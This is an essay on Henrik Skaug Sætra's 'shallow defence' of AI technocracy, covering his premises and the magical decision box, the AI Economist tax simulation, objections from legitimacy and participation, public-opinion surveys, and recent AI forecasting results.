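# Henrik Skaug Sætra's "shallow defence" of technocracy by artificial intelligence

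## The argument and the magical decision box

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) is an article in political theory by the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra. Sætra supposes that artificial intelligence (AI) has become better than people at making policy, and asks whether a society could then let it govern. He considers five objections from political theory and concludes that none of them rules the idea out, as long as people keep control of their society's basic values and can supervise the system, step in when it fails, and scale it back. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy, and he told readers to treat the paper as "null and void" until some AI could.

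Sætra raised the matter early because he feared what he called "AI creep", in which AI spreads from one area to the next until a society has a technocracy that nobody designed or voted for. Public bodies already used AI to identify likely tax evaders, calculate social benefits and predict crime.

### Rule by experts, with the experts replaced

Sætra uses "technocracy" to mean rule by experts in science and technology. It differs from epistocracy, which is rule by those who know most about politics. Plato and John Stuart Mill each proposed a version of epistocracy. In a meritocracy, people hold power because of their mental ability, whatever subject they know about.

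Sætra's technocrats never hold all the power. Citizens or their politicians decide what a good society is, and the technocrats have the authority to work out and carry out the policies that lead there. In an AI technocracy, a machine takes over the technocrats' role. Following the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, Sætra holds that technical questions are political too, so a machine that decided only those questions would still have power over people and would still be ruling them.

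"Algocracy" is a wider term than "AI technocracy". John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses it for governance in which computer algorithms limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. An algocracy doesn't need a machine in charge, and can include an algorithm that selects tax returns when a human auditor asks for them. Danaher expressly leaves aside the case of artificial agents that seize control of government. Sætra's AI technocracy is an extreme form of algocracy because the AI has the authority to make policy and carry it out.

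Much of the traditional case against technocracy is about the flaws of human experts. Experts pursue their own interests and fall into group-think, and giving university graduates extra votes favours whichever classes and races fill the universities. Sætra labels this last kind of complaint "technocrats are people, too". He observes that several of the old arguments apply more easily to humans than to computers, though he grants that algorithms often reproduce human bias. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, similarly argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that decides better than any humans could. Donahue still rejects AI rule, arguing that it leaves a people too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together.

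Sætra then narrows the case to one that is harder to defend. Sadowski and Selinger (2014), in *Creating a taxonomic tool for technocracy and applying it to Silicon Valley*, classify technocracy by the domains where it emerges, the means it uses and the harms it does. Sætra chooses government as the domain and mandates as the means. Mandates are binding rules, unlike nudges, which steer people more informally. He imagines systems that are highly automated and barely transparent. He says the situation is "rigged to trigger the alarms" of anyone who cares about democracy and participation.

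Sætra examines only political harms, in which people lose political power and influence. He leaves out existential harms, such as the reduction of persons to data, and discursive harms, in which technocratic ideas crowd out other ways of discussing a problem. He also sets aside biased decisions, surveillance and loss of liberty. He considers these serious and thinks any real AI technocracy would need oversight to deal with them, but for the sake of argument he assumes a system that uses no data about particular people. An AI government might therefore withstand all five objections he considers and still be unacceptable because of the harms he leaves out.

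Sætra's most contentious choice is to begin without assuming that democracy is good. Sadowski and Selinger wanted to help readers combat technocracy, and he answers that one must first find out whether, and why, it deserves combating. If democracy counts as an ultimate goal from the outset, anything that challenges it is bad by definition. He expects an agnostic stance to allow an honest comparison of the alternatives and to strengthen democracy, because democrats will have to show why it is good instead of merely stating that it is. In the Center for Humans and Machines' online seminar *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2022), he said that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need "new, and stronger, defences" of it.

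The stance is less neutral than it sounds, because the premises of the argument measure politics by the quality of its policies.

### Three premises and a box

The argument runs as follows:

1. A society should evaluate policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. The society should implement whichever policies come out best in that evaluation.
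3. In "certain areas" that have to do with science, engineering, the wider economy and "complex societal" issues, AI outdoes humans both at finding the best policies and at enacting them.

From these premises Sætra draws the preliminary conclusion that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. The second premise rests on the idea that politics is about finding the best policies. He takes this idea from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that government by the people would often fail to give people satisfactory results. Sætra stipulates the third premise and cares little how probable it is, since he wants to know what would follow if it were true.

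To set engineering questions aside, Sætra replaces AI with a "magical decision box" in a thought experiment. A society discovers a box of unknown origin that takes information, constraints and goals and returns decisions. Rigorous testing shows that its policies serve the given goals significantly better than those of human experts, and so far no one has found a major error. Despite trying very hard, people cannot understand how the box works or reconstruct its reasoning, even in retrospect. The question is whether the society should use it.

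The details of the story rule out several objections. Because the tests came out so well, nobody can object that the policies would be bad, and Sætra can leave algorithmic bias out of the discussion. Because the box has no known maker, no company or ministry gains power when people obey it. Its goals come from outside, so it cannot impose an idea of the good society on anyone. This leaves the question of whether people have reason to refuse a government that serves their goals well but that they cannot understand.

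Sætra compares the trust this would take with the philosopher Leibniz's trust in God. Leibniz reasoned that because God is good and made the world, the world must be good, even where it seems otherwise. Sætra argues that if God had made the box, we should use it. But people make AI, many of them for profit, and the systems they build reflect some of their values. Machine learning models can also go badly wrong when circumstances change, as many did when Covid-19 disrupted the ordinary behaviour they had been trained on. Sætra therefore requires robust supervision of any AI that people have made.

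The pandemic example also weakens the case for the box. A record of success is evidence that the box works under the conditions in which it succeeded. When conditions change, people who understand a system can judge whether its methods still apply, but the box's owners would have to wait for the results.

### From deciding better to ruling

Suppose that all three premises are true. The conclusion still does not follow as it stands, for two reasons.

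One problem is that the third premise covers "certain areas", while the conclusion has no such limit. Read strictly, the premises support letting AI make policy only where it has proved superior, with people making it everywhere else. Tax design may be one such area, and it is the field of the "AI Economist" simulation that Sætra uses as his main example. Someone would still have to decide where the AI's authority ends. If the AI decided, it would be setting the extent of its own power. People would need to test it field by field, and the words "complex societal" are too vague to settle where they should stop.

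The other, deeper gap is that the second premise concerns which policies a society should implement, but leaves open who should have the power to choose them. A parliament could take an AI's proposals, debate them and vote them into law. The third premise credits AI with "enacting" policies better than humans, but that word is ambiguous. If it means carrying policies out effectively, it is just another skill, one that civil servants have without ruling anybody. If it means making law, the premise assumes the authority that the argument has to establish. Sætra partly concedes the point when he allows that computers might aid human decision-makers and need not replace them, and he describes AI technocracy as "only one of several possible conclusions".

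David Estlund gave the classic statement of this problem in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. Legitimacy, in his sense, means that the state may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Knowing better gives a person neither, and Estlund calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund does not deny that political expertise exists, and he grants that some other procedure might find the right answers more often than democracy does. His objection would therefore stand even if the third premise were true. Sætra cites Estlund on the privileges of the educated but not on this point, though he later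 distinguishes effective from legitimate authority when he states the objection from legitimacy.

Danaher's reconstruction of the argument for epistocracy, which Estlund sets out to resist, makes the missing step easy to find:

1. There are better and worse outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people have better access to those outcomes than others.
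3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore legitimacy is more likely when authority lies with the people who know best.

Sætra's version of the opening claim is milder, since he judges outcomes by a society's own values, and he replaces the people who know best with AI. His list has no equivalent of step 3, the inference from better knowledge to legitimacy.

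Several principles might supply the missing step from expertise to authority. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the bluntest one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true, and if they were strong enough, only they would need to decide whether it was. Estlund himself proposes that expertise justifies power only when the claim to it is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is at least more satisfactory than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test looks very close to a circular defence of democracy. The first reply weakens the case for bare majority rule,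 but it does not supply the missing principle, because both answers could be inadequate. Estlund had already agreed, in *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too.

The box would do better on Estlund's test than a human elite. Estlund doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who do not could win general acceptance, and rule by the box would place no citizen above another. Sætra relies on something like this when he writes that there would be "no reason for any particular group of people to object to its rule". But a person can object to the box without resenting any other group. On Estlund's view, it is enough that reasonable people could doubt that the box makes the best decisions, and they have grounds for doubt because its origin is unknown and nobody can follow its reasoning.

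Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority would suit Sætra better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that, on this view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them, and that people need to be able to assess its track record but not its reasoning. The box fits that description almost exactly, but a real government might not. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Viehoff argues that an expert's directives have this value only if people can identify what the expert requires more easily than they can weigh the reasons for themselves. Viehoff suspects that citizens in a pluralistic society will mostly have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or will have reason to obey different ones. Sætra avoids this difficulty by stipulating rigorous tests whose results the whole society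 accepts. Outside the thought experiment, people who disagree about whether a policy succeeded will also disagree about the AI's record.

Even someone who cares only about results should hesitate. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) points out that the feasible options may depend on the procedure, so non-experts choosing imperfectly from a better set can get better results than experts choosing perfectly from a worse one. For example, citizens might pay a tax if a parliament passed it but evade the same tax if a machine imposed it.

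Estlund's example of the doctor suggests a more promising route from competence to power. If citizens adopt the box by a legitimate decision, its authority comes from them, and its skill is their reason for choosing it. Sætra already frames the question this way when he asks whether a society should employ the box. Much then depends on whether the citizens can change their minds. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) ties legitimacy to conditional authorization among relative equals, and warns that authorization would become unconditional under a superintelligent agent, because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgment. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that even if AI systems could in theory govern justifiably, they very likely could not do so with proper authority, and that the goal should be to prevent the deployment of all-powerful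 systems.

### Why the defence is shallow

Sætra uses "shallow" in two senses. The three premises are a shallow defence because the argument is incomplete until someone has dealt with the objections to it. The finished article is also shallow because it does not consider everything relevant. Sætra says he has not treated bias, discrimination, agency and liberty in detail, and acknowledges that the future capabilities of AI are somewhat speculative. He also leaves open whether "wicked" political problems, which resist any agreed definition or solution, are open to optimisation.

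The objections he does consider are these:

- People need full political participation in order to be satisfied.
- People will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it.
- Computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing.
- AI is not transparent, so people cannot fully control it.
- Responsibility for political decisions must be clear, and AI makes it less so.

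His answers to them hold only on certain preconditions:

- People decide the fundamental values and direction of society, through a democratic process.
- Control systems allow people to monitor the AI's performance and catch bias and unintended effects.
- Backup arrangements allow people to intervene when the AI fails, or to reduce its role.
- A human council for machine control, or the producers of the AI, answers for what it does.
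- The public has enough education about AI to scrutinise it.

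## Can people choose the values and leave the policies to AI?

Sætra's scheme depends on people choosing the values and AI choosing the policies. He leaves values to people because technocrats have no special expertise in morality, and he does not treat moral questions as ones mathematics could settle. Similar arrangements already exist. In Britain and Norway, for instance, the government chooses an inflation target and the central bank sets interest rates to meet it.

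Sætra's own examples show how hard it is to separate values from policies. He suggests that AI could adjust traffic lights and speed limits to keep cars moving while minimising casualties. Those aims conflict, because lower speeds prevent deaths but lengthen journeys. Somebody has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one death, which is a moral question even though it arises in traffic engineering. His proposal that AI weigh a society's tolerance for risk against economic costs in a pandemic requires the same kind of judgement.

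Sætra concedes that technical questions are also political, which somewhat weakens the scheme. If a policy's technical details are part of its political content, people who vote only on fundamental values leave many political decisions to AI.

The first premise also assumes that a society's values are definite enough to rank policies. Most people want both prosperity and equality, but these values can't be used to rank policies until someone decides how much of one to give up for the other.

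### The AI Economist

Sætra's main example of AI making policy required exactly that decision. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained an AI to set income tax in a small simulated economy. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each worker tries to maximise its own utility, which falls with labour and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last.

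A fifth agent, the planner, sets the taxes. At the start of each of ten tax periods, it chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of each period the workers share the revenue equally. It observes incomes and possessions but not skill or effort. The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They have to learn together because workers change their behaviour in response to taxes, which alters what the taxes achieve. To keep the process stable, Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes and then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

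The planner's reward was the increase in the product of output and equality. Output is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. The reward depends only on coins, whereas the workers' own utility also depends on the labour they did to earn them.

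Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, with the US federal rates of 2018, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rate at each income from the spread of incomes, how strongly people's earnings respond to tax, and how much society values extra money for people at different incomes. The planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez system, which came second. Under the planner, equality was 47 per cent higher and output 11 per cent lower than in the untaxed economy. The planner still scored highest even though the workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

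The comparison somewhat favoured the AI. The planner had been trained on the same score used to compare the two systems, whereas the Saez formula, as Zheng and colleagues applied it, had a slightly different target. A follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), used the version of the Saez system that did best on the score. In one layout of the simulated world, the AI then led by over 12 per cent with four workers and by 8.6 per cent with ten.

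Zheng and colleagues also had people play a simplified version of the game, without trading, for real money. A tax schedule the AI had learned did about as well as the Saez system on output times equality, and significantly better on a measure that gave most weight to the poorest players. Whether the AI's schedule was better than the Saez system therefore depended on the measure.

An economy of four workers cannot show how a tax would work in a country. The simulated workers care only about themselves, and their skill is represented by two numbers, one for building and one for gathering. The human players often blocked one another's way to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse their tax schedule for real use. Later work has also been limited to simulations. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy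 Design* (2021) describes its results as a proof of concept and does not endorse them for policymaking. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a large language model as the planner, which also outperformed the Saez system in a simulated economy.

### Choosing a formula is choosing a policy

Suppose that an AI has worked out, correctly, what three tax policies would do. The figures here are invented.

| Policy | Output | Equality | Output × equality | Output × √equality |
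|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| B | 95 | 0.70 | 66.5 | 79.5 |
| C | 88 | 0.76 | 66.9 | 76.7 |

A society that cares only about output picks A. One that multiplies output by equality, as the AI Economist did, narrowly picks C, and one that multiplies output by the square root of equality picks B. For small changes, a rise in equality of about 1 per cent makes up for a 1 per cent loss of output under the plain product, but the square-root version requires a rise of about 2 per cent. Moving from B to C lowers output by 7.4 per cent and raises equality by 8.6 per cent, which slightly increases the plain product but reduces the square-root version.

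All three policies come from the same forecasts, and citizens who had voted for "prosperity and equality" would have endorsed both mixed formulas. The exponent determines which tax policy is selected, so if engineers pick it, they have made a political decision that looks like a modelling choice.

Sætra could answer that citizens should vote on the formula too. This is technically possible, because Zheng and colleagues built their planner to accept any measure of social welfare. But few people have a view on whether a welfare formula should use square roots. A sensible voter would look at the policies the formulas lead to, A, B and C, and choose among those. The voter would then be choosing a policy, and the AI would be an adviser that draws up the options. People often find out how much they value equality only when they see what they would have to give up for it, and Sætra himself later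 came to hold that goals take shape within the democratic process.

In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country that agrees to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI continuously adjust its taxes to that end. Policymakers would have to specify the goal, the taxes and exemptions that the AI may change, and the data it may see. The purposes of ordinary tax law can be vague, and parties can vote for the same bill for opposite reasons, but an optimiser needs a stated goal, which the public can read and argue about. Mökander and Schroeder regard this as the main democratic benefit of optimisation. They add that uneven enforcement has always softened the effect of laws, so people might discover that they dislike their stated goals when these are pursued rigorously.

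This is a good reply to the charge that optimisation must hide political choices, but it works only if the formula is public and citizens can understand its consequences. A formula can exist without meeting either condition. The public might also choose the exponent but overlook everything the formula leaves out, which the optimiser gives no weight.

Mökander and Schroeder raise a problem that publicity does not solve. The AI they describe runs experiments on taxpayers, learns how they respond and uses the results to shape their behaviour and preferences. An AI that changes what people want helps to set the ends of policy, which in theory are left to people, and not just the means. Sætra also imagines an AI that could "continuously experiment" and keep up with changes in human preferences. If the AI's own policies caused some of those changes, citizens would be giving it goals that it had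 helped to form. Restricting it to tax rates would not entirely prevent this, because tax systems affect attitudes. Mökander and Schroeder cite research in Sweden and the United States which found that people obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules are clear and consistent. Human governments shape their citizens too, so the difference is one of degree, but few ministries can run thousands of trials on the whole population and adjust to each result.

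### Two arguments for keeping AI out

The computer scientist Bryan Ford argues that AI should not define, implement or enforce policy. Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, borrows a design principle from computing that separates a system's tools (mechanism) from the rules for using them (policy). In Ford's view, AI may serve as a tool, for example in a sensor that measures a car's speed, but it may not decide whether the driver deserves suspicion. It may identify houses in an aerial photograph, but it may not even recommend which neighbourhoods the police should watch. Ford would therefore prohibit almost everything that Sætra would hand over to AI.

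Ford's reasons are that people cannot contest rules they cannot read, that AI absorbs the biases in its training data, that relying on past data favours past norms, and that only the governed can judge their own interests. He rejects the compromise in which AI recommends and a human approves, because the human will tend to approve whatever the AI recommends.

The argument about the past applies to systems that imitate old decisions, but not to the AI Economist, which learned by trial and error in a simulation and arrived at a tax schedule unlike any of its rivals. Its weakness was that the simulation was not realistic enough. The line Ford draws is also less clear than his argument requires. An engineer who tunes a speed sensor must decide how many innocent drivers it may flag to catch one more offender, which is the same kind of trade-off as the exponent in the tax formula. Ford's worry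 about rubber-stamping is a stronger objection, and it applies to an adviser that draws up a menu of options as well as to an AI ruler. But a ban on recommendations would also keep a parliament from learning that its favourite policy was likely to fail.

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity objects to the third premise. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), he argues that AI cannot take over political reasoning however far the technology advances. He grants that people could hand politics to machines, but thinks they would get worse decisions. One reason is ambiguity. People have to agree on what a political problem is before they can solve it, and a housing shortage may be a problem of too few homes, too many second homes or low wages. He thinks algorithms need a problem that someone has already defined in clear categories. The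 other reason is contingency, since politics begins when the experts have finished and the evidence still leaves several reasonable options.

Innerarity's argument from ambiguity is out of date. He describes AI as following a "0/1 logic" and points out that a child can recognise a cat after two pictures while a machine needs vast numbers. Current language models interpret vague requests, use context and propose several ways to frame a problem. Yet in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, a later interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), he still maintains that machines need to have everything spelled out.

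Greater intelligence does not remove contingency, however. An AI that knew everything about policies B and C would still need someone to decide between them. This is no reason to think people would decide better, but it suggests that past a certain point the choice no longer depends on who knows best. Innerarity ultimately bases democracy's legitimacy on popular authorisation, not on the quality of its decisions.

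Innerarity also warns against a "democracy of recommendations", in which software infers what people want from their digital footprints, much as online shops do. This would erase Sætra's division between values and policies, because the AI would supply both. Innerarity argues that a democracy should go by the wishes people express. A record of purchases reveals something about a person, but little about what that person thinks the law should be.

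### The third premise in 2026

Sætra stipulated that AI would be better than people at finding policies. Forecasting is the nearest thing to a large-scale test of this, and AI has improved at it very quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

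Other comparisons have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to Wilson's result, because those people and bots competed in the same season. In August, De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

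Parity falls short of the superiority that the third premise requires, though AI may achieve that too if it keeps improving at this rate. There is a larger gap between predicting events and choosing policies. A government deciding on a tax cut wants to know what unemployment will be if it cuts the tax and what it will be if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

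Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments tend to cut taxes in recessions, a tax cut will predict high unemployment without causing it. A policymaker needs to know the causal effect, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. The method can show whether AI tells causes from correlations, at least in a game.

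AI may also be weakest in some of the situations where governments most want help. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as infections in an epidemic or prices in a financial bubble. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. Pandemic response is one of the tasks Sætra suggests for AI, and a good average score on Metaculus would be a poor reason to give AI that task.

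Forecasting skill supports part of the third premise. An AI that predicts as well as professionals, at far lower cost, can examine many more proposals than a ministry could, and better conditional forecasts would make it more useful still. But someone has to devise the proposals, and a forecasting contest does not test that ability. Metaculus can score a forecast by checking what happened, but nobody can judge a tax policy "best" without first choosing between formulas like those that separated A, B and C.

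## Participation and the right to rule

Even if an AI made better policy than people do, citizens would have less to decide. The first two objections Sætra discusses concern this loss. One is that people need full political participation to be satisfied, and the other is that people will not consider a government legitimate if they take no part in it.

### Do people need politics?

The first objection goes back to Aristotle, who called humans political animals. On a common reading, he thought people realise their nature only by governing themselves in a political community, so a society that left policy to a machine would stunt its members even if it made them rich. Sætra replies that Aristotle's texts can also be read differently. The scholar Richard Mulgan finds a case in these texts for withdrawing from politics, or for taking part reluctantly, because they rank the philosopher's life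 above the statesman's. Not everyone shares Aristotle's ranking of activities, either. A hedonist might prefer wealth and leisure to hardship and political activity, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought economic liberty mattered more than a share in government.

The reply from hedonism answers the objection as Sætra words it, because "satisfied" suggests contentment. But Aristotle was writing about living well. On his view, a person could be content under the magical decision box and still live less well, and the hedonist merely disagrees with that view.

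Sætra also questions how much would change, since most citizens do little in politics now and bureaucrats already make many of the decisions. If the objection were sound, it would also count against representative democracy, which large societies can hardly do without. But how much people participate now is a poor guide to what they would miss. Someone who has never been to a council meeting can start going when the council plans to close the local school, and can campaign, stand for election or help to vote the councillors out. If an AI decided which schools to close, that person could still debate the value of education, but could not take part in the decision about the school.

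Sætra concedes that a say over fundamental values alone might not amount to "full" participation. But he expects that more people could take part, because values are easier to understand than policy details. Danaher, by contrast, expects algorithmic governance to reduce participation. The word "full" makes the objection too easy to dismiss, since no large democracy offers full participation. A more plausible requirement is that people have a real chance to influence the decisions that affect them. Representative government can meet this requirement, at least roughly. Sætra's scheme would meet it for values but not for most policies.

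### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Sætra introduces the second objection with the example of a dictator who always makes the best decisions. The objection is that the dictator's authority, though effective, is not legitimate, because the citizens have no political power. This is a claim about the right to rule. When Sætra states the objection formally, however, he writes that people "will not deem" such a government legitimate, which is a prediction about public opinion.

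Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find the same confusion in research on automated decision systems, such as software that helps judges decide on bail. They do not discuss Sætra. They distinguish perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that someone may hold power, from the moral conditions that make holding it permissible. The belief can be wrong, as when people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen before the companies' misconduct came out.

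Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because software seems objective, companies often keep its workings secret, and people stop questioning an institution once it has become part of daily life. That last tendency makes the "AI creep" that Sætra fears more worrying, because a technocracy that grew too slowly for anyone to notice might become widely accepted for that reason. It would then have overcome his second objection as he words it, even though no one had shown that it had a right to rule.

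Perceived legitimacy still matters, because governments depend on the public's cooperation and campaigners can force an institution to change by turning public opinion against it.

### How citizens judge AI decision-makers

Starke and Lünich (2020) tested something close to Sætra's prediction in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. They had 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union sets its annual budget. One group read that politicians decide, another that an AI decides alone, and a third that an AI makes proposals that politicians then pass. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how much say citizens had, how fair and appropriate the process was, whether the budget would achieve its goals, and whether they accepted it.

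The AI that decided alone scored lower than the politicians on all four measures, by 0.49 points for citizens' say, 0.35 for the process, 0.22 for goals and 0.35 for acceptance. The mixed arrangement scored 0.26 points below the politicians on citizens' say, with no detectable difference on the other three measures. Respondents did not rate the existing system highly either, giving it 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' say.

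Respondents rated the same budget lower when a machine had made it. That suggests good policies alone might not win an AI government much approval. But the respondents were not a representative sample, and none of them saw an AI produce a better budget than politicians had, which is what Sætra asks his readers to suppose.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to that supposition by telling people about AI's benefits. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three short texts, on tax, welfare and bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and the advantages this would bring. The rest added a warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its reasoning was hard to follow.

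Average trust in government was 3.21 when humans did the work and 3.71 when AI did it with the benefits described. But people who read about the benefits also felt a greater loss of control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Each of the warnings lowered trust below the level for human officials. The sense of lost control was 4.14 with human officials and about 5.4 with any of the warnings.

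The warning about hidden reasoning nearly describes the magical decision box, so people might trust such a box less than ordinary officials even if they knew its advantages. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because almost any paragraph of bad news would lower people's ratings. Wuttke and colleagues also asked about administering rules, not making them.

People seem much more at ease with AI that advises than with AI that decides. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Respondents rated human decision-makers slightly higher than humans with AI support on giving citizens a say, but there was no detectable difference in how they judged the process or the results. In surveys of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, found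 more support for AI that helps members of parliament than for AI that replaces them in making decisions.

Someone can also think that AI would decide better without thinking that it should rule. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, which is a judgement about competence.

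The experiments therefore give the second objection some support as a prediction about AI that decides alone, but little as a prediction about AI that advises. None of them described Sætra's arrangement, in which citizens keep control of values and the AI has already been shown to work well. Opinion could also shift as people get used to AI.

### Who may authorise whom

Despite the second objection's wording, Sætra's replies to it mostly concern the right to rule. He argues that an AI technocracy would make people more equal than any democracy has, because everyone could debate values and nobody could make policy. This is a fair answer to anyone who bases legitimacy on equality. Stone and Mittelstadt, for instance, favour democratic authorisation because equal influence prevents some people from deciding for others. Under the magical decision box, no citizen would decide for another. But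 a dictator's subjects are also equally powerless, and that does not make the dictator legitimate. With a real AI, the people who built it would also have more influence than everyone else.

Sætra also cites Thomas Hobbes, who held that a government of one, few or many is legitimate because people set it up by social contract to keep everyone secure. They do not need to keep taking part in politics afterwards, but the ruler's authority begins with their agreement, and an AI would need one too.

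His other reply is the instrumental view, on which democracy adds to legitimacy only if it leads to better results. Sætra stipulates that AI makes better policy, so this view favours rule by AI. But the reply will persuade only people who already judge governments by results, not those who think legitimacy depends on procedure.

Stone and Mittelstadt reject the instrumental view for much the same reason as Estlund, that skill alone does not give anyone the right to rule. They add that an illegitimate government can still do justified things, as apartheid South Africa did when it enforced its law against murder. An AI might therefore be justified in many of its decisions and still lack the right to rule.

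Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, give a fuller account of what procedure requires. They distinguish governance *of* AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, from governance *by* AI, in which institutions use AI to govern people. Sætra's AI technocracy is an extreme case of governance by AI, though they do not mention him.

In Erman and Furendal's account, citizens directly authorise some public bodies, such as parliaments, which set society's aims and make coercive decisions. Those bodies then delegate narrower tasks to others, such as welfare agencies, which Erman and Furendal call "mandated entities". They see no objection in principle to an agency using AI to decide welfare claims under existing law, and they allow that AI might even become a mandated entity itself. But they argue that AI cannot replace the authorised bodies, because democracy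 is also an ideal of self-determination, in which the people who must obey the rules have had the chance to take part, as equals, in making them. In their view, better decisions would not make up for losing that chance.

Sætra's AI resembles a mandated entity in that citizens would set its goals. However, it would also enact binding policies, and Erman and Furendal reserve coercive decisions for authorised bodies. On their account, a parliament could pass a tax schedule that an AI had drafted, but the AI could not impose the schedule itself.

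Erman and Furendal reject the suggestion that citizens could authorise an AI as they authorise members of parliament. They argue that this assumes someone has already set the agenda, which the people bound by it should decide together. This answer is incomplete, because members of parliament also set much of the agenda. To exclude an AI that citizens had voted for and could vote out, Erman and Furendal would need to explain why lawmakers must be among the people who live under the laws. Their conclusion is narrower in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), where they hold that handing over "certain forms of decision-making" to AI would harm legitimacy.

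Stone and Mittelstadt suggest a compromise that would suit a modest version of Sætra's scheme. Parliaments give insurers a general power to sell insurance and set limits on it, but leave the premiums to the companies. They could likewise set guidelines for automated systems and leave the technical decisions to experts. This would work for details within a law. But a national tax schedule is a large part of the law itself, and a parliament that delegated it would have little tax policy left to decide.

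### Could citizens help to build the AI?

Sætra hopes to meet the demand for participation by letting citizens shape the algorithms. His main example is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019 and tried out on a service that delivers donated food. The service must choose which organisation receives each donation. Delivering to a nearby one saves the volunteers' time, but one further away may need the food more.

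Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's staff took part in designing the algorithm. Participants chose between possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance and need, and the system used these choices to model how each participant weighed those factors. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system counted the rankings as the participants' votes and combined them into a recommendation.

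Lee and colleagues examined how fair the participants found the process and how the resulting decisions balanced efficiency and equity. Sætra reports that the service became more efficient and that people thought the outcome fairer. He also expects people to learn about algorithms from such projects, which would answer the old argument that democracy is valuable because citizens learn by taking part. He concludes that if people can have both participation and efficiency, there is "little reason to choose sub-optimality".

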